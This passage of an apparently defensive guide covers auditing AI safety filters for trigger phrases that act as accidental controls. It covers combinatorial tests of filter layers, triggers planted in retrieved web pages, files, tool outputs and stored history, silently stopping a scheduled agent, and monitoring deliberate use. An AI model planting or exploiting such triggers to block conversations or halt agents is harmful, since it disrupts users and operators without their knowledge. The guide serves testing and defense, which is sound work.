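Any three layers, each on or off, have eight possible combinations, so six runs miss at least two. In the table, the word list is never off while the input classifier and the injection detector are both on, so the audit would miss an interaction that occurs only in that combination. This could happen in practice, since some of the failures that Zhang, Liu and colleagues found needed three updates.

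Research on ordinary software is somewhat reassuring. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that one or two factors cause most failures, and that all or nearly all involve no more than six. In a NASA database, single settings triggered 67% of the failures, pairs brought the total to 93%, and groups of three to 98%.

These proportions may not apply to AI filters. Presentation slides from NIST (2016) describe software tests as either passing or failing. A classifier or language model may block the same request on some runs and not on others, so testing each combination once is not enough.

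The slides also compare covering arrays with orthogonal arrays, in which each combination appears equally often. Orthogonal arrays can be larger, but their balance makes rates easier to compare. For eight layers, a standard 12-run orthogonal array includes every pair of settings three times and every combination of settings for any three layers at least once. It takes 2,160 requests and is probably a better routine check than the six-run version for any team that can run that many.

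Both arrays leave out factors such as the language of the request, the app or API that delivers it, and the order of events in a long conversation. The team can add the most important of these as extra columns. The position of the trigger needs separate tests.

### Step 5: move the trigger into retrieved text and stored history

The team now repeats its most important tests with the trigger placed in turn in a web page, an uploaded file, a tool's output and an earlier message. Each version needs a matching control, such as the same page with a neutral word in place of the trigger. Without one, the product might be reacting to the page's subject rather than to the trigger.

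Position within a page also matters, as it did for Zhong and colleagues' hidden policies and Aphyr's test string. The team should test at least the top, middle and bottom of a page, hidden text, and code blocks.

To test how a filter interacts with stored history, the team has to continue after the filter fires. It sends several harmless follow-up messages and counts how many fail. If they all fail, it checks whether deleting the last message or removing the page restores the conversation, or whether the user has to start a new one. The team should also test saved memories, summaries of earlier turns and shared chats, because each can carry a trigger somewhere unexpected.

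Agents that run on a schedule need a separate check, because they can stop without an error message, as the Wikipedia agent did. Auditors can plant a trigger, wait for the next scheduled run and see whether anyone gets an alert. If nobody does, a stranger could stop the agent for days without its operator noticing.

The results show who could use the control and how much they could disrupt. A trigger is a minor problem if it works only in the user's own message and affects one answer, but it is serious if it works from a web page and blocks every later message, even when it works only half the time.

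### Step 6: watch for deliberate use after release

Testing before release can't find every trigger, and users may find the ones it missed. After release, the team should record how often each filter fires and break the counts down by the source of the text and by phrase, because a popular trick can be hard to spot in the total. Suppose a filter flags 5,000 requests a day, and 500 people start using a particular phrase once a day to set it off. The total rises by 10%, which might look like an ordinary busy day. But if that phrase normally appears in five flagged requests a day, its count has risen about a hundredfold.

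What people do after a block can also help auditors tell deliberate triggers from accidental ones. People who trigger a filter by accident usually reword the request or complain, while those who do it on purpose have what they wanted and may use the same phrase again. A trigger with many repeat users and few complaints is therefore worth investigating. So is a sudden fall in a filter's trigger rate, since an update may have broken the filter.

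The team should also read the forums and social media where its users talk, since the swearing trick spread there. It should run the paired test from step 3 on any trick it finds before changing anything.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), a NIST report based on three workshops and a literature review, found that methods for monitoring AI after release are still immature. It sorts monitoring into six categories, including whether a system continues to work as intended and whether it is secure against attacks and misuse. Monitoring in those two categories could miss an accidental control, because the filter may be working as intended and the user may not be attacking anything. One person should therefore be responsible for looking for accidental controls.

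Reports from outsiders would help too. NIST's misuse draft recommends paying people who report flaws, but it defines a flaw as something that could lead to misuse, so a researcher who finds that a harmless phrase shuts down a chatbot might not qualify. A company could easily extend its reward scheme to cover such triggers, at least those that work from web pages and files.

### Choosing a repair

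The best repair depends mainly on who supplies the trigger and who is harmed.

| Repair | Works best when | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the trigger | Many people set off the filter by accident | The filter may miss more harmful requests |
| Change the action | The block does more damage than the danger requires | Harmful requests may meet a weaker barrier |
| Separate trusted from untrusted text | Strangers can supply the trigger | Changes throughout the product |
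| Retire a test hook | The trigger has no use outside testing | Developers lose a convenient test |
| Offer an official setting | Users want the effect for themselves | The company must maintain it and may lose usage |

Narrowing the trigger is often the right fix for false positives, but it does less to prevent deliberate use, since a person who wants to set off the filter can look for a phrase that still works. The team also has to check that the narrower filter still catches harmful requests, and small losses are hard to detect. Distinguishing a filter that catches 90% of harmful prompts from one that catches 88% takes about 3,800 such prompts per version if each version is tested on a different set. Testing both on the same set usually reduces that number.

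Changing the action can work better because it removes the reason to set off the filter. If the assistant discards a suspicious web page and carries on, the site owner can still protect the page but can no longer end the visitor's conversation. The new action may be too mild for the worst cases, so a team could keep the hard block for the most severe category of harm and use milder actions for the rest.

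Separating trusted from untrusted text is the most thorough fix when strangers can supply the trigger, but also the hardest. The product has to track which words came from the user, the developer and the web. These labels are easily lost, for instance when the model summarises a web page and the summary becomes part of its own answer. The filter should still check untrusted text, because attackers would otherwise hide harmful instructions there, but a flag on a stranger's text shouldn't count against the user.

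Removing a test hook takes little work, and there is rarely a good reason to delay it. If developers still need the hook, the company can limit it to test accounts.

An official setting suits cases like the swearing trick, where people trigger the filter only to turn off a feature. The setting should turn off the feature without changing the filter, because hiding AI summaries doesn't expose anyone to harmful material, but turning off the filter might. A setting doesn't prevent strangers from planting triggers, since they aren't trying to change the product for themselves.

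Any repair can create new interactions, so after making one the team should repeat the six or twelve runs from step 4 and the tests of retrieved text and stored history. NIST advises considering new attacks after adding safeguards, and the same advice applies when a team removes or weakens one.

### When to leave the control in place

Doing nothing can be the best decision if the person who sets off the filter is the only one affected, the effect ends with the request, and a repair would weaken a filter that prevents serious harm. If the swearing trick works because of a filter for explicit searches, it meets the first two conditions and perhaps the third.

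Even a harmless accidental control is unfair to people who haven't heard of it or can't use it, such as pupils who aren't supposed to swear. People may also come to rely on it and then lose it without warning after a routine update. These are good reasons to add an official setting, and they get stronger as more people use the control. They aren't strong reasons to remove the control before that setting exists, since that would leave everyone worse off.

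A team that leaves an accidental control in place should write down why, tell its support staff, and decide what would make it reconsider. New product features are more important to watch than the number of users. For example, a trigger that is harmless while only the user can type it lets strangers interfere once the assistant starts reading the user's email.
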